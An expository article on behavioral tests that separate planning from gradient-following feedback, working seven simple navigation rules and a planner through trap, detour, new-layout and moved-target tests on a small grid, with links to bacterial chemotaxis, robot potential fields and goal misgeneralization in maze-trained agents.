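# Behavioral tests that separate planning from gradient-following feedback

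## What the four tests are and which simple rules they are meant to exclude

Behavioral tests for planning use only an agent's movements to try to determine whether it works out a route before it moves or reacts step by step to what it senses. The agent may be an animal, a cell, a robot or a computer program, and the target is usually food, a light or a marked square on a grid. Planning and reacting often produce the same path, which makes them hard to tell apart.

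William James gave an early statement of the contrast in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly straight to a nearby magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they stay pressed against the card and never travel round its edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing stands between them, but when he meets a wall he climbs it or finds another way. James's second example compares air bubbles with a frog, each released at the bottom of a vessel of water beneath an upturned jar. The bubbles rise and lodge under the glass, though a small descent toward the rim would free them. The frog searches until it gets under the rim and up to the air. James called this "the fixed end, the varying means" and took the pursuit of a future end, with a choice of means, as the mark of mind.

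The frog is a weaker example than Romeo because an animal that swims upward, and swims about at random whenever something stops it, will eventually find the rim without knowing where it is. James also reported experiments by the physiologist Goltz in which frogs without their cerebral hemispheres often came back down and got out from under the jar, just as intact frogs do. Goltz concluded that the hemispheres are not the seat of intellectual power in frogs, but the result could equally mean that getting out from under a jar takes very little intellect.

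### Feedback, gradients and planning

Feedback here means that the remaining error controls the next action. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), an early paper in what became cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), called this negative feedback, in which signals from the goal hold back movements that would otherwise overshoot it. A thermostat, for example, compares the room's temperature with its setting and runs the heater while the room is too cold.

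A gradient is the change in a quantity from place to place, and its direction is the one in which the quantity rises fastest. The smell of bread grows stronger toward a bakery, so a walker who follows the smell is climbing a gradient. A local maximum is a place where the quantity is higher than at every neighboring place, even if it is higher somewhere farther away. A hiker in fog who only steps uphill can end up on a knoll, across the valley from the mountain. James's card creates a local maximum for the filings, because no small movement would bring them closer to the magnet.

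A feedback rule is a fixed rule that determines the next move from present sensing, plus at most a small memory, without predicting later states. A planner chooses actions by using a model of its surroundings to compare the predicted results of action sequences. For example, a driver is planning when he uses a road map to compare a route over the bridge with one through the tunnel and picks the quicker one before setting off. An agent that chooses this way is a planner even if it chooses badly. With a bad map, the driver may arrive later than someone who simply followed the signs.

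Some behavior falls between following feedback and planning. Rosenblueth and colleagues pointed out that an amoeba merely follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse will be. The cat predicts, so it does more than a feedback rule as defined here. But it predicts only the mouse's path, and the chase doesn't require it to compare several possible courses of its own.

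### Why reaching the same end from many starts is not enough

An agent that reaches James's fixed end from any starting point does not by itself show foresight. Von Bertalanffy (1968), in *General System Theory*, used the word equifinality for a system's ability to reach the same final state from different initial conditions and in different ways. The embryologist Hans Driesch had found that a normal sea urchin can develop from a whole egg, half of a divided egg, or two fused eggs. Driesch thought no physical process could do this and inferred a soul-like factor that steers development in foresight of the finished animal. Von Bertalanffy answered that Driesch was relying on the physics of closed systems, such as planets in their orbits, where a different start gives a different outcome. An open system, which exchanges matter with its surroundings, must show equifinality insofar as it settles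 into a steady state. Von Bertalanffy therefore listed equifinality separately from feedback and from "true" purposiveness, in which foresight of the goal determines present behavior, and he blamed much confusion on failing to distinguish the three.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees brings a house to 20 whether the morning begins at 8 degrees or at 16, and it does so without predicting anything. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) uses the thermostat as its test case and argues that whether a thermostat has a goal depends on the observer's prior commitments. Whether a system plans is a narrower question that can be answered without settling that one.

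Bacteria show the same thing with movement in space. *Escherichia coli* swims in nearly straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that point it in a new direction. In a uniform fluid, according to *Run-and-tumble particles learning chemotaxis* (2025), a run lasts 1 second on average and a tumble 0.1 seconds. When food is present, runs toward it last longer, which biases the cell's random walk in that direction. The cell does this by comparing the concentration now with the concentration a moment ago. *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network with reduced number of components* (2025) describes the two parts this requires, a fast one that senses and a slower one whose adaptation makes the short-term comparison possible. The slower part is the cell's only memory for the task. Cells released on any side of a food source tend to gather at it without having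 a map.

A formal method for judging from an object's track whether it is an agent has the same limit. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes a moving object in a toy grid world either as a "device" with a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs or as an "agent" that optimizes some function, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each description is given the object's behavior. But in an empty room, "step toward the target" and "take the shortest route to the target" produce the same track. An observer who chooses the agent description therefore knows what the movement achieves, but not whether anything compared routes beforehand.

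*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, either from behavior or by probing an agent's internal states. The four tests don't need such a measurement. Each sets up a situation in which a particular rule would fail, so success is evidence against that rule, whatever we call the agent.

### Seven rules that do without planning

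Greedy ascent always moves to the neighboring place where the sensed signal is strongest, so an agent needs some way to compare places. *Individual bacterial cells can use spatial sensing of chemical gradients to direct chemotaxis on surfaces* (2024) distinguishes two ways cells do this: they measure the chemical at different points along the cell body, or at successive moments as they travel. Noisy ascent is greedy ascent with random moves mixed in. The swimming bacterium is a rough example, and James's frog may be another.

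Spreading-field ascent is greedy ascent on a signal that flows around walls, as a diffusing scent does. The agent can get through openings just by climbing the signal, because the signal has already spread through them. Trail avoidance means climbing a signal while staying away from places already visited.

Boundary following needs very little memory. The agent heads for the target until it touches an obstacle, then follows its edge until some condition for leaving it is met, such as a clear straight path to the target.

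The two remaining rules depend on learning and carry more memory than a feedback rule strictly allows. A fixed route is a stored sequence of moves, or a stored move for each place, learned in one layout. The commuter who turns left at the church without thinking about it is following one. A successor map stores predictions of which places tend to follow each place, and combines them with the current location of the reward. In symbols, the worth of standing at place *s* is

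V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′),

where the sum runs over all places s′, M(s, s′) is how often the agent tends to visit s′ after s (early visits count for more than late ones), and R(s′) is the reward now at s′. The agent moves to the neighbor with the highest total. This comes close to planning, since M consists of predictions. But they are averages over past journeys, and at the moment of choice the agent adds them up without comparing one sequence of actions with another.

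### The four tests

In the trap test, the agent cannot reach the target by moves that each improve the sensed signal. For an agent that steers by sight, the trap can be a pocket-shaped wall between it and the target. The agent walks into the pocket and reaches the point nearest the target, where every way out first takes it farther away. The test is meant to exclude greedy ascent, because an agent that escapes has accepted a weaker signal for a while, presumably to reach a stronger one later. An agent moving at random can also escape, so the time an agent takes and the number of dead ends it tries matter as much as whether it gets out.

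The first-move-away test uses a layout in which every short route starts by increasing the straight-line distance to the target. Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath (2017), in *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, trace the reasoning to the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, who thought such detours were a good test of whether an animal had worked out the route in its mind before moving. An agent may reach a trap only after learning something by bumping into walls, but here the difficult choice comes at the start, so the evidence is the first move of the first trial. A correct first move is still weak evidence of planning. If the agent can only go left or right and just one side is open, a random choice succeeds half the time, and Kabadayi and colleagues note that robots without any internal map have solved a detour used to test chicks. Failure is also weak evidence, because an animal that knows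 the way round may be unable to move away from food it can see.

In the new-layout test, the experimenter arranges the obstacles in a way the agent has never met. The test is meant to exclude the rule of following a fixed route, so a success should mean that the agent used the walls in front of it rather than a memory of other walls. The new layout must block the old route, because otherwise an agent that follows the old route would still succeed. The test can only exclude rules that learn a layout, so it can't exclude boundary following, which stores none.

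In the unsensed-target test, the target has moved and no present sensory gradient leads to it, but the agent has learned of the move in another way, such as by watching it before a screen came down or by being told. A person passes if they hear by telephone that the spare key is now in the shed and walk there by a route they have never used for that purpose. Rules that climb a signal from the target have no signal to climb. For *E. coli*, *Drift velocity of bacterial chemotaxis in dynamic chemical environments* (2025) notes that running and tumbling amount to a random walk without a chemical gradient. Success is meant to show that the agent combined a new fact about the target with what it already knew of the layout. The agent must receive the news because even a perfect planner could only search without it. Of the seven rules, the successor map is the most likely to pass this test, because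 it stores the reward's location as a separate entry that the agent can change at once.

### Two meanings of "away from the target"

The trap test refers to the sensed signal, and the first-move-away test refers to straight-line distance. The two are easy to confuse and agree in an open field, but they differ when there are walls.

Suppose a floor-to-ceiling screen extends from the left wall of a room and ends 3 meters to the right of an agent standing against it. The target is directly behind the screen, 1 meter from the agent. The path distance, which is the length of the shortest open route, is about 6.16 meters, with 3 meters along the screen and 3.16 meters back to the target. If the agent steps 1 meter to the right, the straight-line distance grows from 1 meter to 1.41, while the path distance shrinks from 6.16 meters to 5.16.

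What the agent senses during that step depends on the screen. If the screen is glass and the agent steers by how large the target looks, the signal gets weaker and a greedy climber will not take the step. If the screen is solid and the agent steers by scent in still air, the scent has to come round the free end and is stronger on that side, so a greedy climber takes the same step at once. An observer would see the agent turn away from its target and start a detour, although it is only following the scent. The first-move-away test therefore cannot exclude spreading-field ascent unless the experimenter also controls what spreads round the screen. Whether a layout traps an agent depends on which signal the agent uses.

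The starting point also matters, because a layout can look like a detour without requiring the agent to move away from the target first. If the agent begins 1 meter back from the same screen, with the target 2 meters away, it can walk diagonally to the free end. The first meter of that shortest route slightly reduces its straight-line distance to the target, to 1.93 meters.

### Goals and habits in small AI agents

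When a small AI agent pursues the wrong target in a new setting, researchers have to ask whether it has a goal or only a habit. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to find cheese in computer-generated mazes, always with the cheese in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. The agent may have the goal of reaching that corner by any open route, or only a habit, such as favoring openings that lead up or right. These possibilities predict different behavior in a maze where the route to the corner begins with a long stretch down and to the left. An agent that has the goal and can plan will reach the corner, while one with only the habit will end up in a dead end. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) makes a similar distinction, arguing that a goal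 can override behavior that does not serve it, while a habit may not be rational at all. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVOKE*, apply the distinction to language-model agents by keeping the situation fixed and changing the goal. On a shopping site's checkout page, an agent that should buy now must place the order, and an agent that should revise its selection must go back to the cart, so a habit tied to the page cannot be right in both cases. Consistent choices alone do not show whether an agent has a goal or a habit. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, offered 108 small maze agents pairs of objects, most of which the agents had never had as targets, and found that one score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the pairs held back for checking. A stable goal would produce such an ordering,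 but so would a feedback rule that responds more strongly to crosses than to rings.

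## Every rule run through every test on one small grid

A reader can run all seven rules and a planner by hand on a grid of 42 squares. In the drawing below, S is the start, T is the target and # is a wall. An address such as (3,4) gives the column, then the row, with row 1 at the top. The agent moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and can't leave the grid.

```
        column
        1  2  3  4  5  6
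row 1   .  .  .  .  .  .
row 2   .  .  #  #  #  .
row 3   .  .  .  .  #  .
row 4   .  .  S  .  #  T
row 5   .  .  .  .  #  .
row 6   .  .  #  #  #  .
row 7   .  .  .  .  .  .
```

The walls form a pocket that opens to the left. The agent starts inside it, and the target lies just behind the back wall.

City-block distance is the number of columns plus the number of rows between a square and the target, ignoring walls. It is the grid equivalent of straight-line distance. Path distance is counted in steps.

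```
City-block distance        Path distance

8  7  6  5  4  3            8   7   6   5   4   3
7  6  #  #  #  2            9   8   #   #   #   2
6  5  4  3  #  1           10   9  10  11   #   1
5  4  3  2  #  0           11  10  11  12   #   0
6  5  4  3  #  1           10   9  10  11   #   1
7  6  #  #  #  2            9   8   #   #   #   2
8  7  6  5  4  3            8   7   6   5   4   3
```

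City-block distance and path distance agree along the top and bottom rows. Inside the pocket, city-block distance falls toward the back square, (4,4), while path distance rises. That square has the lowest city-block distance in the pocket, 2, and the highest path distance on the whole grid, 12.

A planner with a correct map needs 11 steps. One shortest route goes left to (2,4), up to (2,1), right along the top row to (6,1) and down to the target. There are four such routes, two over the top and two underneath, and they begin with a move left, up or down. Each of those moves raises the city-block distance to the target from 3 to 4, so the same layout works for both the trap test and the first-move-away test.

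### Getting out of the pocket

Suppose the agent senses a signal that grows stronger as the city-block distance shrinks, as a light behind glass might. Greedy ascent moves the agent right until it reaches (4,4), at distance 2. The wall blocks the next move right, and the other three moves lead back to distance 3, so the agent stays where it is. Robots that steer by a potential field have the same problem. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the method as treating the robot as a particle that the goal attracts and obstacles repel, and that moves in the direction of steepest descent. In *Multi-UAV Formation Cooperative Obstacle Avoidance and Adaptive Shape Deformation Control* (2026), a simulated group of drones guided only by such a field flew into the first of several U-shaped traps and stopped there. Its success rate was 0 percent.

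Noisy ascent eventually escapes the pocket, and the grid shows how long that takes. At each tick, the agent picks one of the four directions at random. It makes the move if the distance wouldn't rise. If the distance would rise by 1, it moves with probability exp(−1/*t*), where *t* is a temperature that sets how random the agent is. Every way out of the pocket passes through (2,1) or (2,7), both at distance 7, so the agent's distance must rise by 5 from its lowest point in the pocket.

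At low temperature the agent spends nearly all its time at (4,4) and about exp(−4/*t*) of its time at (2,2), which is four units higher. From (2,2) it tries the upward move a quarter of the time and accepts it with probability exp(−1/*t*). From (2,1) it is about as likely to fall back as to go on to (3,1). A second exit at the bottom of the grid doubles the chance of escape, which is about 2 × ½ × ¼ × exp(−5/*t*) per tick, so the average wait is about 4 × exp(5/*t*) ticks. That is about 2 billion ticks at *t* = 0.25 and on the order of 100,000 at *t* = 0.5.

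*Metropolis Random Walks Escape Deep Basins Faster in Higher Dimensions* (Ramachandran and Krishnamachari, 2026) proves the exponential growth for the same rule in square basins that rise by one unit at each step outward. In a flat, two-dimensional basin of depth *N*, the average wait grows as exp(*N*/*t*) divided by *N*, because a bigger basin has a longer rim with more places to leave. The pocket has only two exits however deep it is, so its wait is not shortened in this way. Noisy ascent therefore passes the trap test, but an experimenter who records the time can usually tell it from a planner.

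Spreading-field ascent has no trouble at all, because its scent grows stronger as the path distance shrinks. From the start, the squares to the left, above and below are at path distance 10, and (4,4) is at 12. The agent steps out of the pocket at once and reaches the target in 11 steps. Its moves match the planner's from first to last. (The concentration of a real scent isn't exactly a count of steps, so the path may differ a little.)

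An agent that follows the boundary also gets out, but it has to touch the wall first. Keeping the wall on its right, it steps to (4,4), then goes up to (4,3), left to (2,3), up to (2,1), along the top row and down the far side. It takes 13 steps, only two more than the planner.

Whether this works depends on when the agent leaves the wall. *A Comparative Study of Bug Algorithms for Robot Navigation* (McGuire, de Croon and Tuyls, 2018) reviews a family of rules for this. Under the simplest, the agent leaves the wall as soon as the way toward the target is free. On the grid, that agent steps up to (4,3), finds the move back down to (4,4) both free and closer to the target, and repeats the two moves forever. Under a version called Com1, the agent also remembers how far it was from the target when it hit the wall, and leaves only when it is closer than that. It hit the wall at distance 2, so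 it follows the wall until (6,3), one step from the target, and reaches the target in 13 steps.

Trail avoidance needs more memory, because the agent has to record where it has been. It always moves to the neighboring square it has visited least, breaking ties first by the strongest signal and then in the order up, down, left, right. It goes to the back of the pocket, circles through (2,3) and (2,5), comes back in and goes round again. It climbs to (2,2) on its 19th move and arrives after 27 steps. A different order of preference would change the count, but the agent wanders early on because the signal keeps drawing it back into the pocket. Slime moulds also escape traps by avoiding their trails. Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012), in *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments*, found that 96 percent of slime moulds reached sugar behind a U-shaped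 barrier within five days, against 33 percent when a coating of slime hid their trails.

An agent using either of the two learned rules escapes the pocket as easily as the planner if it has already learned the layout. A fixed route over the top is a stored list of moves: left once, up three times, right four times, down three times. The route takes 11 steps, starts by moving away from the target and never touches the pocket's back wall. An agent that has practiced here can pass the trap test and the first-move-away test perfectly without seeing the grid.

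A successor map does it by a different calculation. With a single reward, at the target, the sum that gives a square's value V(s) shrinks to one term, the expected visits to the target. If the agent learned its map by wandering at random, then for every square *s* other than the target

V(s) = γ × (average of V over the open neighbors of s),

where γ is a number just under 1 that discounts the future. An average can't exceed its largest member, so every square has at least one neighbor with a higher value than its own. There are no false peaks, and an agent that always moves to the best neighbor must reach the target. Nor can (4,4) be the best first move, because a wanderer at the back of the pocket has to come out past the neighboring squares before it can get anywhere. The agent starts by moving away without looking ahead at the time. The price is storage: the grid has 33 open squares,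 so the map holds 33 × 33 = 1,089 numbers, while a stored move for each place takes 33 at most.

The first-move-away test separates these agents sharply. Greedy ascent, boundary following and trail avoidance all move right, the first because the signal is stronger there, the second because it has touched nothing yet and the third because it has no trail yet to avoid. But one correct first move is even weaker evidence here than in a choice between left and right, because three of the four possible moves begin a shortest route. For noisy ascent the chance that the first actual move leads away is

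3 × exp(−1/*t*) / (1 + 3 × exp(−1/*t*)),

which is 52 percent at *t* = 1. Ten correct first moves in ten fresh trials would happen about once in 630 tries at that temperature. A planner would produce them every time.

### A new wall across the old route

Closing squares (1,2) and (2,2) blocks the route over the top. The lower route is as long as before, so a planner that has seen the new wall still needs 11 steps. Its first move is left or down, since up now leads only into a dead end.

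The fixed route fails on its third move, which is up from (2,3) into the new wall. Storing a move for each place rather than a list of moves doesn't help, because the stored move at (2,3) is also up. *When Remembering and Planning are Worth it* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of relying on stored moves over many layouts. Simulated agents crossed a 15-by-15 grid every day to find food. One kind stored the last move it had made at each place and fell back on the least-visited squares when the stored route failed. In a world where nothing changed and no move went astray, it averaged 39 steps a day, against 18 for an agent that built a map and planned. When a tenth of the barriers moved each day and 2 percent of moves went astray, it averaged 209 steps, against 80 for the planning agent.

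A boundary follower has no learned route to unlearn. With the wall on its right, it goes up and left to (1,3), follows the grid's edge down column 1 and along the bottom row, and arrives after 17 steps. With the wall on its left, it would have gone straight to the lower exit and arrived after 13. The 4-step difference comes from which side it favors, not from any knowledge of the layout. Trail avoidance, with the same preferences as before, takes 31 steps. Noisy ascent waits about twice as long as before because only one exit is left. Spreading-field ascent again needs 11 steps, once the old scent has cleared from the top and the new scent has settled. Greedy ascent gets stuck at (4,4), as before.

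The successor map does poorly when a passage is blocked because its predictions still include routes through it. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) tested this in simulation in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*. They blocked a passage in a small maze and let the agent learn of the block only by standing next to it and trying to get through. The agent updated its predictions for that place but not for places farther back along the route, so when it returned to the start, it headed for the barrier again. To correct those earlier predictions, it would have had to walk the route from farther back.

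The grid's original layout is symmetric about row 4, so a map learned by wandering perfectly evenly gives the upper and lower routes equal value, and the agent takes the open one half the time by chance. If it wandered even slightly more in the top half, it goes up and gets stuck.

A planner that hasn't seen the new wall may set off over the top, discover the block at (2,3) and turn back, taking 13 steps, or 15 if it also tries the gap at (1,2). The same weakness appears in a larger maze. In *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) ran simulated agents through 25 layouts of a 10-by-10 maze, changing the layout every ten trials. Their planning agents reached the goal more often than the others but made some poor choices early in a new layout, before their maps were accurate. Agents that relied on stored values for each action often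 failed when the new route led away from the goal.

### A target that moves without a trace

For the unsensed-target test, the experimenter restores the original walls, moves the target to (1,1), removes any scent or light, and announces the new coordinates. A planner takes 5 steps, for instance one left, three up and one more left.

The fixed route still takes the agent to (6,4), passing through (2,1), right next to the target. An agent with a successor map does much better if it has already explored the whole grid, because the announcement updates its reward entry. Russek and colleagues found this too. Their successor-map agent explored a maze at random and was then placed directly on a new spot, where it found reward. On its first trial from the start, it took the shortest path to that spot.

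Without a signal, noisy ascent wanders at random, and trail avoidance searches the grid fairly thoroughly, so it will eventually reach (1,1) without using the news.

However, the result depends on how the agent learns of the move. If it can turn the announced address into a direction, greedy ascent walks straight to (1,1) in 5 steps, because nothing is in the way. One agent that Madani and colleagues tested worked this way, heading for where it remembered yesterday's food instead of following a smell. It needed to know where it was and where the food had been, but it did no planning. Boundary following passes in the same way, without touching a wall. A moved target therefore excludes rules that need a live signal, but an agent with a remembered address and a sense of direction can still pass unless something blocks its path.

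### The full table

The table gives every result on this grid. The first two columns use the original walls and target, in a layout the agent knows. The new-layout test adds the wall at (1,2) and (2,2). The unsensed-target test keeps the original walls but moves the target to (1,1).

| Rule | Trap | First move away | New layout | Unsensed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy ascent | Fails: jams at (4,4) | Fails: moves right, where the signal is stronger | Fails: jams at (4,4) | Fails without a signal; passes if it can head for a told address, because the way is clear |
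| Noisy ascent | Passes slowly: the wait grows roughly as exp(5/*t*) | Passes only by chance, so repeated trials expose it | Passes slowly: about twice the wait, with one exit left | Fails without a signal; finds the target only by wandering |
| Spreading-field ascent | Passes: 11 steps, if the scent goes round the walls | Passes: the scent is weaker to the right | Passes: 11 steps, once the new scent has settled | Fails: there is no scent |
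| Boundary following | Passes only after contact: 13 steps | Fails: moves right until it touches the wall | Passes only after contact: 17 steps, or 13 with the wall on its left | Passes once informed, if it can turn the address into a direction |
| Trail avoidance | Passes slowly: 27 steps | Fails: it has no trail yet to avoid | Passes slowly: 31 steps | Fails as ascent; finds the target by searching |
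| Fixed route | Passes in a familiar layout: 11 steps | Passes in a familiar layout, from memory | Fails: the new wall blocks the stored move | Fails: goes to the old target |
| Successor map | Passes in a familiar layout | Passes in a familiar layout | Fails until relearned, apart from a lucky tie | Passes once informed |
| Planner | Passes: 11 steps | Passes | Passes: 11 steps if it has seen the wall, 13 or 15 if it runs into it | Passes once informed: 5 steps |

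Several rules pass each test, but only the planner passes all four under the conditions given. Spreading-field ascent fails only when there is no scent, and a successor map fails only when the wall moves. An experimenter who ran only the first three tests with food that smells, or only the first, second and fourth in a familiar maze, could report that an agent passed every test even though it never compared two routes.

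Giving the four tests one after another also lets an agent use a different rule for each, following scent when there is some and going to a remembered address when there isn't. It is better to combine the demands in one trial, so that every rule leads to the wrong choice.

### Moving the wall and the target at once

We close (1,2) and (2,2) again, but this time we let the agent see the new wall before it moves. We then announce that the target is at (1,1), with no scent anywhere. In the drawing, N is the new target and o is the old one.

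```
        column
        1  2  3  4  5  6
row 1   N  .  .  .  .  .
row 2   #  #  #  #  #  .
row 3   .  .  .  .  #  .
row 4   .  .  S  .  #  o
row 5   .  .  .  .  #  .
row 6   .  .  #  #  #  .
row 7   .  .  .  .  .  .
```

The city-block distance from the start to the new target is 5, but the shortest open route takes 19 steps. It goes down and out of the pocket, along the bottom row, up column 6 past the old target, and back along the top row. A planner may step left first, but its first vertical move is down.

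The other rules go up. A greedy climber given the target's location moves up and left until it gets stuck at (1,3), two squares from the target with the wall in between. Trail avoidance starts the same way. A boundary follower moves up toward the target until it touches the wall. The fixed route always goes up here.

With the old successor map, the agent's first vertical move is up because each square just above row 4 has a higher value than the one just below it. In the layout the agent learned, the lower half of the grid mirrors the upper half. A wanderer starting below row 4 must cross row 4 to reach (1,1), so on average it arrives later than one starting from the matching square above. Seeing a wall from a distance doesn't change the map, because the agent updates it only from its own moves.

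Going down once still has other explanations. If some scent from the old target at (6,4) remains, it reaches the start only from below now that the top is closed, so an agent that follows it goes down. An agent that noticed the wall but missed the announcement also goes down, because it is still trying to reach (6,4). So does an agent with the crude rule "avoid the side that has just closed".

A second target address controls for all three. In half of the trials, the walls stay the same but the announced address is (1,3), which is two squares from (1,1) but on the near side of the wall. The shortest route is now 3 steps, and its first vertical move is up. An agent drawn by old scent, or one that avoids the closed side, goes down for both addresses. Greedy ascent, boundary following, the fixed route and the old successor map go up for both. Only an agent that uses path distances in the new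 layout goes down for (1,1) and up for (1,3). Guessing would produce ten correct choices in a row about once in a thousand tries.

The agent mustn't walk around in the new layout beforehand, because it would then be able to answer both announcements correctly with a successor map relearned there. If the same two announcements are repeated, the agent could also learn a habit for each. Mirror images and quarter turns of the grid give eight versions of the layout, and two announcements in each make 16 different trials.

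### Scoring the first choice

The first vertical move matters so much because the rules perform better once the agent starts hitting obstacles. In the combined test, a boundary follower with the wall on its right touches the barrier, goes back down column 1 and round the grid, and reaches (1,1) in 23 steps. The planner needs 19. Recording only arrival would count both as successes, and timing them would show a small difference that could disappear if the planner walked more slowly. Their first vertical moves clearly distinguish them, because the planner goes down while the boundary follower goes up towards the barrier.

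Average performance over many trials can hide the difference as well. Madani and colleagues compared their planning agent with one that followed the smell of food and, when blocked, moved to the squares it had visited least. On 15-by-15 grids with barriers on 30 percent of the squares, the planner averaged 80 steps and the smell follower 99, but the planner's median was 35 and the smell follower's was 33. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the smell follower could always sense the food's direction, while the planner had to find the food on the first day. Step counts generally mix the effects of planning with those of better sensing, luck and the ease of the maze.

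Russek and colleagues score their simulated agents on the first trial after a change, before the agents can learn from trying the new arrangement. They treat failure on that trial as a categorical difference between methods, because no setting of the learning rate or other parameters made a failing method pass, although some settings made a capable method fail. Likewise, on the grid, reliably correct first choices count against every rule that predicts the wrong choice, but a wrong choice may come from a planner that sees poorly or forgets announced changes.

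Even the combined test is passed by one rule that is only closely related to planning. *A Dynamic Route Finder for the Cognitive Map* (Reid and Staddon, 1998) describes a model animal with a stored map of its surroundings. Expectation of reward spreads from each place on the map to its neighbors, like heat, but can't cross a known barrier. At each step the animal moves to the neighboring place with the highest expectation, which is greedy ascent on a field in its own memory. In the paper's simulations, the animal took a nearly shortest route around a U-shaped barrier once it had bumped into every part of the barrier and so added it to the map.

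Given the wall and the new address on this grid, expectation would spread from (1,1) along the only open route and reach the start from below, so the model would go down. If the address were (1,3), it would go up. Reid and Staddon present the model as evidence that such behavior needs a map but no overview of the problem. Under the definition used here, the model isn't a planner, because it never compares one sequence of moves with another. But the distinction is slight, since robots use a similar procedure that engineers ordinarily count as path planning. This procedure, called wavefront expansion, numbers the squares outward from the target. The combined test can establish that the agent used the new wall and the new address together to work out which way was open, whatever calculation it used.

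Timing might also help distinguish spreading from planning. If expectation moves one square per update, it needs 19 updates to get from (1,1) to the start, and an agent released sooner would have no slope to follow. Reid and Staddon similarly predict that a dog that sees food at a distant place, then at a nearer one, and is released immediately may run to the distant place first, because expectation from the nearer one hasn't had time to spread. A planner that searches step by step also needs longer for longer routes, so a delay alone wouldn't distinguish the two, but a preference that reverses when the wait is short would favor spreading.

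## What has been proved about rules that use only local information

The grid shows how each rule behaves in one layout. Engineers and computer scientists have proved how some of these rules behave in every layout of a given kind. Their proofs also show how much an experimenter can conclude from an agent's movements alone.

### Potential fields

The artificial potential field, which trapped the simulated drones, is a version of greedy ascent in which low values are good and the robot moves downhill. Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, proposed it as a fast way to keep robot arms and vehicles from hitting things while they move. In the form that *Principles of Robot Autonomy* gives, the potential at a position q is

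U(q) = ½ a g² + ½ b (1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)²,

where g is the distance from q to the goal, ρ is the distance to the nearest obstacle, and a and b set the strengths of the goal's attraction and the obstacles' repulsion. The second term counts only when ρ is less than ρ₀, the distance at which obstacles begin to matter. The robot needs to know only where the goal is and what is close by.

A deep enough pocket always traps such a robot. Suppose a spot near the back of the pocket is more than ρ₀ from every wall. Only the attraction contributes to the potential there, so the potential is lower than anywhere across the mouth of the pocket, which is farther from the goal. The potential is infinite at the walls. Because it is continuous, it must have a lowest point in the pocket or on its boundary. That point can't be on the walls or across the mouth, so it lies inside. Changing a or b doesn't help, because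 the argument works for any values.

A robot that would get stuck behind a long flat wall can slide around a round post. At some point in front of the post, the attraction and the repulsion cancel, each with strength a × g, where g is the robot's distance from the goal. If the robot is nudged a small distance y sideways, the attraction pulls it back toward the line to the goal with strength a × y. The repulsion points away from the center of the post, so it pushes the robot outward with strength a × g × y/c, where c is the robot's distance from that center. The goal lies beyond the center, so g is larger than c, the outward push is stronger, and the robot slides around the post. The repulsion from a long flat wall has no sideways part, so the attraction brings the robot back to the line, where it stays.

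Paternain, Koditschek and Ribeiro (2016), in *Navigation Functions for Convex Potentials in a Space with Convex Obstacles*, proved conditions of this kind for obstacles without hollows. The field a robot builds from what it senses nearby still has a single minimum, very close to the goal, if either the goal is not close to the edge of an obstacle, or the obstacles are not too flat and the attraction is not much steeper in one direction than in another. A post or a boulder therefore does not work as a trap test, because an agent without memory can get around it. The experimenter needs a pocket or a broad wall.

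Khatib acknowledged that a robot could come to rest before reaching its goal and attributed this to the method's local view of the robot's surroundings. He suggested that a higher-level planner should supply intermediate goals. Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, adopted a similar arrangement for their robot CARMEL after finding that simple escape rules tended to produce roundabout paths. CARMEL used feedback most of the time, monitored its own progress, and called a route planner only when it detected a trap. A trap test that records only whether the robot gets out would not distinguish the feedback phase from the planning phase.

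### Fields without false minima

A designer can build a field that has no traps. Rimon and Koditschek (1990), in *Exact robot navigation in geometrically complicated but topologically simple spaces*, call such a field a navigation function. It is smooth except at the obstacles' sharp corners, has its only minimum at the goal, and reaches its maximum exactly at the edges of the obstacles. They build one by mathematically stretching a complicated layout into a disc with round holes. They already had a formula for such a field on the disc, so they carry its values back to the original layout. The method can handle a pocket if the designer describes its wall as a chain of overlapping bars.

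A robot that moves downhill on this field reaches the goal from almost every starting point. With the round post, for example, a robot that approaches exactly along the line through the center stops at the balance point. Rimon and Koditschek note that no smooth control rule that stays fixed over time can eliminate every such failure.

The designer needs the whole map to build the field. Rimon and Koditschek assume perfect knowledge of every obstacle beforehand, an assumption they call unrealistic. The abstract of *Exact Robot Navigation Using Artificial Potential Functions* describes the field as encoding complete information about the free space and the goal. The robot uses only the slope at its current position, but that slope depends even on distant walls.

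*Navigation functions* (LaValle, 2020) gives a version for grids that assigns a number to each cell. The number must be zero at the goal and infinite wherever the goal can't be reached, and from every other cell the greedy move must lead to a lower number. LaValle's example is an airport terminal where the gate numbers rise with distance from the exit, so a passenger who has never been there can get out by walking toward lower numbers.

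The best navigation function gives the exact total weight of the steps left on the best route. It is a value function, which assigns each state a number for how good it is to be there if one acts well from then on, except that here lower numbers are better. On a grid where every step has the same weight, the number is the path distance to the target. Any place at path distance d has a neighbor at distance d − 1, so an agent that always moves to the lowest-numbered neighbor arrives in exactly d steps. It makes any detour correctly from the first move, however far the route leads away from the target. The trap test and the first-move-away test therefore can't distinguish a planner from an agent that reads correct numbers off a list.

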